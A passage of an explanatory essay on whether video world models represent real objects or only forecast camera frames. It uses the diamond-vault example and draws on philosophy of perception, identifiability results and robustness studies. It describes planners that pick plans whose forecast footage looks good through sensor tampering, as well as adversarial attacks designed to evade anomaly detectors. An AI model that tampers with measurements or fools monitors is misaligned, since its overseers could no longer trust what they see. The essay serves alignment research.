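| Difference | 0 | about 0.8 |

In the tampered history the two hypotheses differ greatly, by 0.8. But if only one history in a hundred is like this, the average difference over all histories is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008.

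Labels for where the diamond really is would not help much to distinguish $W$ from $C$ with such a mix. Suppose a probe outputs "there" whenever the encoded probability is above one half. If the latent encodes $W$, the probe is right in 90% of the honest histories and 80% of the tampered ones, or 89.9% overall. If the latent encodes $C$, it is right in 90% and 20%, or 89.3% overall. A tester would need a very large sample to notice the difference, and with 60 scenes drawn at random there is a 55% chance that none contains any tampering.

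An occlusion test still teaches something. Take three hypotheses about the latent and begin by treating them as equally likely. A latent that encodes only the current frame would pass a good occlusion test by luck, say with probability 0.05. A latent that encodes $C$ and one that encodes $W$ would each pass with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a pass and rescales the results to add up to 1:

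| The latent encodes | Before | Chance of a pass | After one pass | After a second, independent pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current frame | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| What the camera will show | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Where the object is | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The pass all but eliminates the hypothesis that the latent has no memory. The camera and world hypotheses remain tied, and a thousand more passes would leave them tied, because each pass multiplies both by the same number. Someone who started out thinking the world hypothesis three times as likely would also end up thinking so. (Real passes are weaker evidence than this even against a model without memory, given the shortcuts that testers have found.)

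So any reason to prefer the world hypothesis has to come from outside the test results. One possible reason is economy. A single variable for the ball's location can help a network forecast the frame after the screen goes up, the view from another angle and the moment when the ball hits the wall, while a separate memory for each forecast seems wasteful. This is a decent argument, but it is much weaker than it would be if good forecasting required a variable for the hidden object.

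### A state made of forecasts

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, showed that forecasts of observations can do all the predictive work of a hidden state. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations. Its prediction is the probability that those observations will occur, in order, if the machine takes those actions. A **predictive state representation** is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_q$:

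$$p(h) = \big[\,P(\tau_1 \mid h), \; \ldots, \; P(\tau_q \mid h)\,\big]$$

A list of test predictions qualifies as a state if it is enough to work out the prediction for every other test. On this approach, the state is a forecast defined only in terms of actions and observations.

Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The machine observes a 1 if it resets the system when it is already at the right-hand end, and a 0 after any other action. While the system floats, the machine observes only zeros, much as a camera records only a screen. But the chance that a reset would give a 1 still changes. It is 1 right after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls towards 0.2 as the floats continue.

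Two predictions are enough to forecast this system exactly, while no fixed number of recent observations is. They are the chance of a 1 from an immediate reset and the chance of a 1 from a reset after one more float. Together they determine how many floats there have been, which in turn determines how likely each of the five positions is. A probe trained to estimate the hidden position from these two predictions could therefore do as well as the history allows, even though both are only about what the machine will observe.

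Littman and colleagues proved that this is not a peculiarity of the example. The usual way to model a partly hidden system is a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), which lists the hidden states, how actions change them and what each one makes observable. For any POMDP with $n$ hidden states, there is a predictive representation with at most $n$ tests. The idea of the proof is to write down, for each test, its probability of success from each hidden state. This gives a vector of $n$ numbers per test. At most $n$ such vectors can be linearly independent, so every further test is a weighted sum of the ones already on the list, and so is its prediction. (The pair in the floating example beats this bound, but it needs a nonlinear rule for updating. The linear version uses five tests.)

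The same construction shows where forecasts and the world do come apart, because a full predictive representation covers every action the machine could take, including ones it has no plan to take. Ignore the curtain for a moment and consider four possible states of the vault:

| State of the vault | Chance of a diamond on camera: just look | Clear the lens, then look |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, lens clear | 1 | 1 |
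| Diamond gone, lens clear | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond there, picture in front | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond gone, picture in front | 1 | 0 |

In the tampered history, the third state has probability 0.2 and the fourth 0.8. The forecast for just looking is 1, and the forecast for clearing the lens and then looking is 0.2, which equals $W$. A latent that held forecasts for all possible actions would therefore contain the truth about the diamond, as a prediction about the camera. So the camera hypothesis is a worry about narrow forecasts, which cover only what the camera will show under the current plan.

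If the machine has no action that removes the picture, and the picture never falls, the last two rows become identical for every test. A predictive representation then merges the two states and forecasts just as well, although the diamond's owner would care greatly about the difference. Kim states the general proposition that a latent can preserve everything that matters for predicting observations and still discard distinctions that affect reward. A latent that holds the exact probability of every complete world state loses nothing needed for forecasting, because anyone who knows how the system works can compute the forecasts from those probabilities. Neither point establishes how much a trained predictor computes beyond the forecasts it needs.

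### The distality problem

Philosophers have long had the same dispute about perception, called the **distality problem**. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates it with a toad. Worms reliably activate a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain by way of light, a worm-shaped image on the retina and signals in the optic nerve. Most people want to say that the cells represent a worm, but the retinal image activates them just as reliably, so the problem is to explain what makes that true. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external things and not light waves or retinal images, and argues that a theory of perception has to account for this.

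This is nearly the choice between $W$ and $C$, with a camera in place of the retina and a latent in place of the toad's midbrain. One difference is that the image on the retina comes before the activity in the midbrain, whereas the camera hypothesis concerns frames that have not arrived yet. But in both cases something near the sensor correlates with something in the world, and the evidence fits either one being what is represented.

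Fred Dretske tried to settle such questions with an objective notion of information. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the definition runs as follows. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{while}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A signal usually carries several pieces of information, one nested in another. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, if bells ring only when someone presses the button, that someone is pressing the button. By this standard a latent could carry information about the coming frame and about the ball at once, and there would be no need to choose.

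That result holds only if the chain is unbroken. The required probability is 1, so in the curtain example, with its 0.1 chance of theft, the latent doesn't carry the information that the diamond is there. Dretske also requires more than a correlation. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would have been the same if the other room had been cold. Applied to a latent, this requirement gives the dispute a definite question, which is whether the latent would have been different if the diamond had been gone but the camera had still shown one. Occlusion tests leave out the cases that would answer it.

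Another approach starts from perceptual constancy, the ability to respond to a thing in the same way while its effect on the senses varies. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, describe the version Tyler Burge defended in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Someone who walks around a square table receives many differently shaped images but perceives one table with one shape. For Burge, this kind of constancy is necessary and sufficient for a sensory system to represent things perceptually.

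Schulte uses constancy to answer the question about the toad, in an argument Balthazar recounts in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. A prey-like object one centimetre high covers 2 degrees of the toad's retina from far away and 32 degrees from close up, and the cells respond either way. The object is present every time but no single pattern on the retina is, so Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object.

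The argument carries over to video models fairly well. If a latent stays the same while the ball's image grows, shrinks or moves across the frame, the latent does not stand for any one arrangement of pixels. But it could stand for a list of alternatives. The cells might represent "retinal pattern 1 or pattern 2 or pattern 3", and so on through every pattern that a worm can cause. One of these patterns is present whenever the worm is, so constancy cannot rule out this interpretation. For a predictor, the list contains every frame that would count as showing the ball, and "one of these frames is coming" is precisely what $C$ measures.

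Schulte replies that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. A worm is a more natural candidate than a long list of retinal patterns. Garson finds this ad hoc and prefers an older answer of Dretske's, which depends on learning. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may later learn to recognise them by smell. Because the rat can always add new signs, the function of its snake-detector can't be to detect a finite list of sensory patterns, and the only remaining candidate is the snake. This answer helps less with a predictor whose training is over. Its weights no longer change, so its network maps a fixed set of inputs to any given latent, unless the model can learn new signs from the history it receives.

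The appeal to naturalness is a claim about which hypothesis is more likely before the test. That claim may be reasonable for a toad. A toad that responds to worm-shaped images with no worm behind them goes hungry, so selection would favor toads that can tell worms from images. But training doesn't penalize a predictor that forecasts the right frame when the object in it is fake. The comparison with animals therefore gives the world hypothesis less support than it might seem to.

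Balthazar describes a case similar to a model trained only on honest film. An animal has the machinery for constancy, but its ancestors lived where the light never varied, so each outer object always produced the same pattern of stimulation. Because the object and the pattern were present on exactly the same occasions, nothing in that history favours one over the other as the cause the animal's visual system evolved to respond to. Balthazar calls this a minor objection, since Schulte could probably modify the theory to deal with it. Training film does vary in viewpoint and lighting, but that variation only separates the object from any single pattern. To separate the object from the whole list of patterns, the history would have to include occasions when a pattern on the list appeared without the object.

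Many different scenes can produce the same image, and on Burge's account, perceptual systems settle on one of them by discounting unlikely causes. Tables that keep changing shape are rare, so the system perceives a table with a fixed shape. A photograph held up to the vault camera's lens is rare too, so such a system might well respond to it as it does to a diamond. Burge would count that response as a mistake about the diamond, not as a correct report about the camera. So even if constancy makes a latent refer to the object, the latent could still be wrong about it.

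Adams and Maher doubt that constancy is enough even for reference. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, they argue that any response can equally well count as a response to several different things. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that newer information-based theories still attribute content at the wrong distance. These disputes show that decades of work on brains have not produced an agreed rule for identifying the represented object from a pattern of successful responses, though they don't show that latents encode only frames.

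### What the recovery theorems assume

Since May 2026, several papers have proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, a model trained by prediction must recover the true state of the world, up to some harmless relabelling. Researchers call this **identifiability**. If the conditions held for video models, we would no longer need to defend the world hypothesis with philosophical arguments.

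Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a training method that pulls together the encodings of neighbouring views, such as two frames of a film, while it keeps the encodings as a whole spread out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Their world state $w$ consists of $N$ independent Gaussian variables that drift over time. (They call these variables "latent", in the sense of hidden from the observer.) An unknown function $g$ turns the state into an observation, $o = g(w)$, and the network computes $z = f(o)$. They prove that training reaches its best possible score only if

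$$z = f(g(w)) = Qw$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The latents are then the true variables seen from a different angle.

The proof depends on how predictable different functions of $w$ are. Any encoding splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If each variable has correlation $\rho$ between one view and the next, the part of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Training favours encodings that change little between views, so any distortion of the true variables lowers the score. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among the worlds they consider, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

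In simulations that met the assumptions, the recovered variables matched the true ones almost perfectly, with over 99.9% of the variance explained for up to 2,048 variables. For images of a simulated two-jointed arm, the explained variance reached 95% when the joint angles were sampled to suit the theorem, but never exceeded 50% when they came from the arm's movements during a task.

For the vault, the assumption that matters most is that $g$ gives no two world states the same observation. Recovery requires this because the network has to give the same $z$ to any two states that produce the same observation, whereas a rotation sends different states to different latents. If two states of the vault look alike, $z = Qw$ is therefore impossible, however the network is trained. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*,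 which extends the result to machines that act. They take $g$ to be invertible so that "the observation still contains the full state".

In such a world nothing is ever out of sight. Even a photograph of the diamond would differ from the real thing in some detail of the frame. If the frames determine where the diamond is, a complete forecast of the frames does too, so the world and camera hypotheses imply that the same information is available. The theorems therefore prove recovery in a setting that excludes the hard version of the problem, in which the frames are the same whether or not the diamond is there.

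These results could still help with an easier version of the problem, in which the fake fools people but leaves traces that a network could detect. But their other assumptions fit that version poorly. They assume Gaussian quantities that drift, whereas the diamond is either in the room or not, and a theft changes that suddenly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues also require training data with enough variation in every kind of action. Where actions vary little in some direction, a model can have a small training error and still make large errors about what actions in that direction would do. Plans that tamper with a camera are presumably among the rarest actions in ordinary data. A model can also recover the full state in a form that is hard to use, because each learned variable may still mix several physical ones. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a way to separate them.

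Some results do allow for observations that leave things out. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) has a simple case, a point that moves round a circle by a fixed angle $\theta$ per step while the observer sees only its horizontal position $y$. The current $y$ is not enough to predict the next one, because the point could be on the upper or the lower half of the circle. Two successive readings are enough. The hidden vertical position at the earlier of the two moments is

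$$\frac{y_{t-1}\cos\theta - y_t}{\sin\theta}$$

(as long as $\sin\theta$ is not zero), and everything afterwards follows from it. This is the most basic form of object permanence, in which earlier observations provide information missing from the current view.

The general condition comes from control theory, where a system is observable if a long enough record of its outputs determines its state. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) uses observability as a sufficient condition for reconstructing the state from past outputs, and notes that the theory is less developed for nonlinear systems than for linear ones. *Identify then Realize* (2026) similarly requires different states to produce different windows of recent observations. A ball that always rolls at constant speed behind a screen meets this condition, since its earlier positions determine the hidden one.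 The condition fails if two vaults in different states produce the same frames from first to last, however long the window is.

Even where recovery is possible in principle, current models fall short of it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if different world states give different latents and if predicting the next latent gives the same result as letting the world take a step and then encoding it. They tested three well-known models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and a two-jointed arm, and found that none was faithful. With the cart, forecasts by the models trained on images diverged from what actually happened within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards, so high reward does not show that a model is faithful.

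Probes can also miss the failure. In a controlled trial with the cart, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state as the latent and added noise only to the rule that moved it forward. Probes still decoded the state perfectly while the forecasts and the reward got worse. Nothing in these tasks blocked the camera's view or gave it a false image.

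## How tampering differs from occlusion, noise and pretence

Even if a model's latents represent the ball itself, we need the third premise to conclude that they would also hold the truth about the diamond. That premise is that what holds when a screen blocks the view also holds when someone fools the camera. Researchers have tested models on several cases between these two in which the model lacks a true view of an object.

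### Five kinds of misleading observation

A **benign occlusion** blocks the view of an object while the camera truly shows whatever is in front of it. **Random corruption** is damage that nobody aimed at anything, such as snow, blur or a camera that freezes. In a **pretended action**, a person goes through the motions without doing the thing, for example by closing a hand just above a cup and lifting nothing. An **adversarial perturbation** is a change to the image that someone has calculated to make a network misread it, often so slight that people don't notice. **Sensor tampering** makes the camera show a coherent scene that isn't the real one, as the picture of the diamond does. (In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), the related term "measurement tampering" covers AI systems that manipulate several measurements so that results look good.)

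| | Does the frame show that information is missing? | Will later frames correct the error? | Does the false signal depend on the fact of interest? | Was the case selected because it looks good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign occlusion | Yes | Usually, when the view clears | No | No |
| Random corruption | Usually, but not if the camera freezes | Yes, if the sensor recovers | No | No |
| Pretended action | The lack of contact is itself visible | Often, because the cup is still on the table | Yes, the gesture goes with the absence of the real action | Partly, if the performer wants to be convincing |
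| Adversarial perturbation | Not to a person | Yes, if the attack stops | If the attacker wants it to | For its effect on the network |
| Sensor tampering | No | Only if something exposes it | Yes | Yes, if a planner chose it by its forecast video |

Occlusion and tampering have opposite entries in every column. A frame that shows a screen also shows that the camera can't see behind it, so a model can fall back on earlier frames. When a picture of the diamond covers the lens, the frame shows a diamond on a pedestal and gives the model no reason to do so. The screen eventually lifts and the camera shows whether the ball is there, but the picture can stay in place permanently, and each new frame then seems to confirm the error. In an ordinary film, the screen's position doesn't depend on whether there is a ball behind it, whereas people put up a picture of a diamond mostly when they are stealing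 the real one. Nobody chooses a screen for how good the film will look, but a planner like the SmartVault's chooses the plan with the best-looking forecast.

In some cases, these answers are mixed. If a burglar hangs a coat over the lens, the frame clearly lacks information, but the coat is there because of the burglary. If the camera freezes on an old frame, the failure is as hard to see as it would be with a picture in front of the lens, but the freeze doesn't depend on a burglary. A test with harmless screens covers neither case.

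### What a frame is worth as evidence

Two cameras can give false frames equally often and still differ greatly in how far anyone should trust them. Let $D$ be the event that the diamond is on its pedestal. A frame that shows a diamond should multiply the odds of $D$ by the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{frame shows a diamond} \mid D)}{P(\text{frame shows a diamond} \mid \text{not } D)}$$

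In an invented vault, the chance of theft is 1 in 10. A good camera shows a diamond 99% of the time if the diamond is there and 1% of the time if it isn't. A second camera is equally good, except that 5% of the time, at random, it freezes on an old frame with the diamond in it. A third never freezes, but half of all thieves put a picture of the diamond in front of it, so the picture is also there 5% of the time.

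| Camera | Shows a diamond if it is there | Shows a diamond if it is gone | $\Lambda$ | Chance of theft after such a frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good camera | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 1 in 892 |
| Freezes at random | 0.99 | 0.06 | 17 | 1 in 151 |
| Picture in half of all thefts | 0.99 | 0.51 | 2 | 1 in 19 |

A model that had learned only from random failures how far to trust frames would underestimate the chance of theft by a factor of eight once thieves started using pictures. An ordinary screen, by contrast, is equally likely to be in view whether or not the diamond is behind it, so $\Lambda$ is 1 and the chance of theft stays at 1 in 10.

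### Damaged and partly hidden film

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested four video encoders on corruption, occlusion and pretence. V-JEPA 2.1 and the older V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting the encodings of hidden patches of video. VideoMAEv2 learned by restoring the hidden pixels, and Google's VideoPrism learned partly by matching videos to text. Each encoder has about 300 million parameters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained the same kind of probe on each to recognise which of 174 everyday actions a clip shows, such as pushing something from left to right.

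Four video models were tested on 500 clips damaged in six ways, including snow, blur and warping, at three strengths. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every strength, followed by V-JEPA 2. Warping lowered accuracy the most for all four models. On a second collection, first-person film of people cooking, V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy fell from 79.2% on clean clips to 62.9% on the most heavily damaged ones, while VideoPrism's fell from 34.1% to 14.9%.

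The occlusion tests used 1,720 clips, with parts hidden by a grey square moving across the picture, a run of frozen frames, or small blocks of the video blanked out at random. With half of the blocks blank, V-JEPA 2.1 still recognised 46.1% of the actions and VideoPrism 2.7%, while guessing would get about 0.6%. VideoPrism was already much weaker on a similar set of clean clips, at 20.6% against 63.6%, but it also lost a larger share of its accuracy, almost nine tenths compared with a little over a quarter for V-JEPA 2.1.

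By another common measure, VideoPrism was the most stable of the four. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way. Between the clean and the half-blank clips, VideoPrism's features kept a similarity above 0.98. A simple case shows how that can happen. Let the features of every clip be the sum of a part of length 10 that all clips share and a part of length 1, at right angles to it, that identifies the action. If the damage replaces the second part with an unrelated one, the similarity is still

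$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

although nothing about the action is left. VideoPrism does seem to give very different inputs similar features. The similarity between a clip and a single frame of it, repeated, averaged 0.86, and even for pure noise the similarity to the original clip stayed above 0.77.

Anyone who compares latents from an honest vault and a tampered one could make the same mistake. A similarity of 0.98 would not show whether the model had registered the theft. Finding that out requires a probe for the diamond's presence, used on examples where the tester knows whether the diamond is there.

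High accuracy under this kind of occlusion also requires less than object permanence does. The probe only has to recognise an action from what remains visible, and the moving square never hides any part of the picture for long. V-JEPA 2 kept 94% of its accuracy on the cooking films with the moving square, but in Xie and Alanwar's test the same model's completion network lost track of a hidden moving ball almost immediately.

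### Noisy and outdated frames in planning

Alrasheed and colleagues then tested whether these differences matter to an agent that plans with a world model, a predictor that forecasts the results of possible actions. They attached the same small predictor and planner to each encoder and had a simulated robot open a drawer or close a door. On clean frames, the robot succeeded in 59 and 58 of 60 attempts with the two V-JEPA encoders, 21 with VideoMAEv2 and 19 with VideoPrism. Under noise, snow and missing patches, it succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 40 with V-JEPA 2, 12 with VideoPrism and one with VideoMAEv2.

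Intermediate images from an expert's run helped guide the planner. To test whether the predictor also helped, the researchers replaced it with an untrained one in some trials. With V-JEPA 2.1 in snow, the robot's success at closing the door dropped from 28 of 30 attempts to none. With V-JEPA 2 on clean frames, it dropped only from 28 to 27, so the robot could do that task without forecasting anything useful.

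Most of this damage is easy to spot in the frame, but some is not. In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) fed ten kinds of degraded input to a world model that plans how a simulated robot moves a drawer. In one condition, they replaced the latest frame with the previous one, which looks normal but is out of date. They measured how far each degradation shifted the latents, relative to the change over one normal step, and how much of that shift remained in the forecast five steps ahead. They also recorded how the plan that was best on clean frames ranked among 300 candidates with degraded input.

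| Degradation | Shift in the latents | Share left in the forecast | Median rank of the best clean plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed frames | 2.22 | 0.08 | 1 |
| An earlier frame replaced by an older one | 0.79 | 0.04 | 1 |
| The latest frame replaced by the one before | 0.79 | 0.57 | 19 |

The predictor recovers well from overexposure, probably because the frame still shows the drawer where it is. The outdated frame shifts the latents much less but harms the forecast more, probably because it clearly shows an earlier moment and the predictor starts from there. The size of the shift in the latents is evidently a poor guide to how much a failure harms the forecast. Of the accidental failures, the outdated frame is the most like tampering.

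In a separate check, Lee and Zhang gave the model a current frame after a run of delayed ones. Its decisions moved closer to those it made on clean frames in 7 of 10 cases, but only by a median of 17% for the first action, so one current frame did not undo the error. The effect of overexposed or delayed frames on the robot's success is unclear. It succeeded in 60% of tasks with clean frames, 50% with overexposed frames and 66% with delayed frames, but with 50 tasks none of these differences is statistically reliable.

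The losses are clearer in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), where most of the world models tested became much worse at planning after mild changes to the scene's appearance.

One defence is to have the agent ignore sensors that surprise it. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, built this into agents for simulated driving and navigation. Let $p(z \mid h)$ be what the model expects before it receives the new readings, and $q(z \mid h, x)$ its estimate once it has received a set of readings $x$. The agent keeps the subset of sensors for which the two differ least:

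$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z \mid h, x)\,\big\|\,p(z \mid h)\,\big]$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The method preserved performance under noise, glare, jitter and other faults. It depends on faults being surprising, and in the tests with several sensors at least one sensor always worked.

If a thief stole a diamond from a vault with two cameras and put a picture of it in front of one, that camera would show what the model expects, while the other would suddenly show an empty pedestal. A rule that discards unexpected observations would tend to reject the accurate camera. An adversary can also plan around a detector. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes false observations designed with statistical detectability in mind, which worked against both people and AI agents with anomaly detectors.

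### Pretended actions

Pretence is closer to the vault case because someone is creating a false impression. Alrasheed and colleagues used 1,992 clips in 22 classes with labels such as "Pretending to pick something up". They judged that in 13 of the classes, only fine details, such as an empty grasp or water that doesn't flow, distinguish the pretended action from the real one. The V-JEPA encoders did better than VideoMAEv2 on nearly every class, with the largest lead on those 13. Some classes, including pretending to take something from somewhere, were especially hard for all four encoders.

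A model that passes this test can distinguish a gesture from its effect. That is a real achievement, since the hand moves in much the same way in both cases, and robustness to snow or blur gives no assurance of it. (The V-JEPA encoders were the strongest on both, but four encoders that differ in many respects can't show that one skill brings the other.)

The model still relies on an accurate camera. When a person pretends to pick up a cup, the film shows their fingers closing on air and the cup staying on the table, so the frames contain the evidence that the cup was not picked up. If someone fed the model doctored film in which the cup rises with the hand, the better the model had learned to recognise contact, the more reliably it would answer that the person picked up the cup. In the vault, the equivalent of pretence is a robber who mimes taking the diamond while it stays in full view.

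### Adversarial images

Tolerance of ordinary occlusion gives little protection against an image designed to mislead. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) covered about 6.5% of a simulated robot's camera picture. The robot succeeded in 97.65% of attempts with a clear view, 81.45% with a random pattern over that area, and none with a pattern optimised to disturb the encoder. Both patterns hid the same part of the scene, so the difference between them came from their content. After the researchers removed the optimised pattern, the robot's commands recovered quickly, but the physical consequences of its earlier mistakes remained.

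The damage from tampering also depends on how well the attacker searches. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks found by a more effective search with attacks from baseline methods on 26 Atari games. The normalised drop in reward was 1.034 for the better search and 0.497 for the baseline. A tester who tries a few handmade cases may therefore wrongly conclude that an agent is robust. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 control tasks and found that early or frequent perturbations did the most harm. Cleaning up the input recovered little performance once the attacker took the cleaning into account.

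A better defence is an encoder that gives altered and unaltered versions of an image nearly the same latent. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) showed that slight changes to an image could make four world models encode a false state. On three control tasks, the changes made one of these models rate a plan suited to the false state above the plan suited to the real one in 63% to 90% of cases. Retraining the encoder lowered this to between 7% and 15%.

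Training the predictor on altered images helped little, and Rathbun and colleagues prove that no predictor can make up for an encoder that gives images of two different states the same latent. The predictor must forecast the same future for both, so when the real futures differ, at least one forecast is wrong.

If two vaults produce the same frame, even a robust encoder can't tell them apart from that frame. Rathbun and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each image still determines the true state after the attack, and by not allowing an attacker to replace the whole scene. Their defence makes the encoder read the frame correctly, but a frame from the tampered vault shows a diamond. To detect the theft, a model would need other evidence, such as earlier frames or the actions in the plan.

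### A picture and a fake

Christiano and colleagues mention both a tampered camera and a fake diamond as ways a plan could go wrong, but strictly speaking, the fake diamond tampers with the scene and not the sensor. A picture in front of the lens cuts the camera off from the whole room, so a guard who walked in would not appear on screen. With a fake on the pedestal, the camera still works and the guard would appear. Every frame shows the room as it is, and the viewer is wrong only about the diamond.

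A second camera would expose the picture but not the fake. The picture might also fall down, whereas someone would probably have to test the stone to discover the swap. The diamond could still be behind the picture, as it was with probability 0.2 in the earlier example, but a fake on the pedestal means the real diamond is not there.

The swap can even happen during an ordinary occlusion. A curtain closes in front of the diamond, a thief replaces it with a lookalike, and the curtain opens again. In a test of object permanence, the apparent return of the diamond would count as the correct ending. Later frames normally correct a mistake about a hidden object, but here they would reinforce the mistaken belief that the original diamond is still there.

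The difference also affects what the owner should ask. Christiano and colleagues suggest it might be enough to ask the predictor whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. The honest answer is "No" if there is a picture in front of the lens. But if a fake has replaced the diamond, a literal-minded reporter could honestly answer "Yes", because there is a sparkling stone on the pedestal, so the owner would have to ask about the diamond itself.

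The two cases also differ in what the predictor must take into account. It has to account for the picture in some way to forecast that a guard who enters will not appear on screen. If the fake stone is good enough, the guard appears as usual and the stone looks the same, so the right forecast is the same whichever stone is on the pedestal.

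## What a predictor can leave uncomputed behind a false picture

Training scores a predictor only on the frames it forecasts. Keeping track of a ball helps the score while a screen hides the ball. When a good enough false picture hides the diamond, keeping track of the diamond no longer helps, so a model may never compute where the diamond is.

### What forgetting costs

In a hypothetical set of films, a ball rolls behind a screen that later lifts, and in half of the films the ball is still there. A predictor that retains information about the ball from earlier frames might justifiably give 95% probability to one outcome, while a predictor that has lost this information can only give each outcome 50%. A standard training loss for a forecast is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. When the screen lifts, the first predictor has an average loss of 0.29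 bits and the second has a loss of 1 bit. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, so the difference of 0.71 bits favours retaining the information.

To put this generally, let $F$ be the future frames. Split the contents of the history and plan into the clues $e$ about where the object is and everything else, $k$. A predictor that drops the clues but is otherwise perfect has an extra loss of

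$$I(F ; e \mid k)$$

on average, where $I$ is mutual information as before. For the ball this is 0.71 bits.

Now put a picture of the diamond in front of the vault camera. Suppose the picture is perfect and will stay up for as long as anyone asks for a forecast. Write $D$ for whether the real diamond is there. Given the history and plan, the future frames are independent of it:

$$P(F \mid h, a, D) = P(F \mid h, a)$$

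Telling the predictor where the diamond is would not improve its forecast. This equation alone doesn't distinguish the picture from the screen, because it also holds for the ball in any film where the earlier frames determine where the ball is. But behind the picture, the predictor can also discard the clues without making its forecast worse, because $P(F \mid k, e) = P(F \mid k)$ as long as $k$ records that a picture covers the lens.

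Few pictures are that reliable. With the same invented odds for the diamond as for the ball, the losses in bits are:

| | Object forgotten | Object tracked | Cost of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that lifts | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Picture that falls down in 1 film out of 100 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| Picture that never falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one training film in a hundred contains a picture, the middle row averages 0.00007 bits per film. Almost any other use of the network's capacity would lower the loss by more.

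Training neither rewards nor penalizes the predictor for tracking what is behind a false picture. Whatever mechanism the network learned for curtains and screens might keep running there, and might even give the right answer, but no later frame would correct it if it went wrong.

### Forecasts without the diamond

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has compared an efficient predictor to a lazy data structure, which computes a value only when the program needs it. If the camera will show only the picture, predicting what the camera shows doesn't require the real diamond's location. A lazy predictor would therefore not compute that location, and its latents would contain no answer for a reporter to translate.

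A predictor can also postpone a computation rather than skip it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many video models. A transformer keeps a record of its earlier inputs and can look things up in it at any time, so it does not need to carry a finished summary of the past from one moment to the next. It could leave a hidden ball's location uncomputed while the screen is down, then work it out from the old frames when the screen rises. Its forecasts would be right, but a probe of its latents in the meantime could fail to find the ball.

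Teoh and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a second training task, in which a small extra network must predict the transformer's next latent from the current latent and the next piece of input. They prove that if both tasks succeed completely, the latent is a **belief state**, a summary that is as useful as the whole history for predicting the future. In the proof, they decode the next piece of input from the latent, use it to update the latent, and repeat these steps to the end of the sequence. This works only if the latent already holds everything relevant to the rest of the sequence.

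But a belief state that contains everything relevant to the rest of the sequence need not include the diamond. An older definition, which Teoh and colleagues quote from work on planning by Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), requires a belief state to contain everything the past reveals about the current state of the world. The two definitions agree as long as every hidden fact will eventually affect an observation. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports experiments that meet this condition, in which transformers learned to predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states form a fractal pattern, and a linear projection of the network's activations closely reproduced it. The definitions differ when a false picture is perfect and lasting, because the facts it hides never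 affect an observation. The training task of Teoh and colleagues guarantees only a belief state that contains what is relevant to future input.

Some evidence suggests that networks merge states that require the same forecast. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on transcripts of the board game Othello to predict the next move. The models' top choice was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones.

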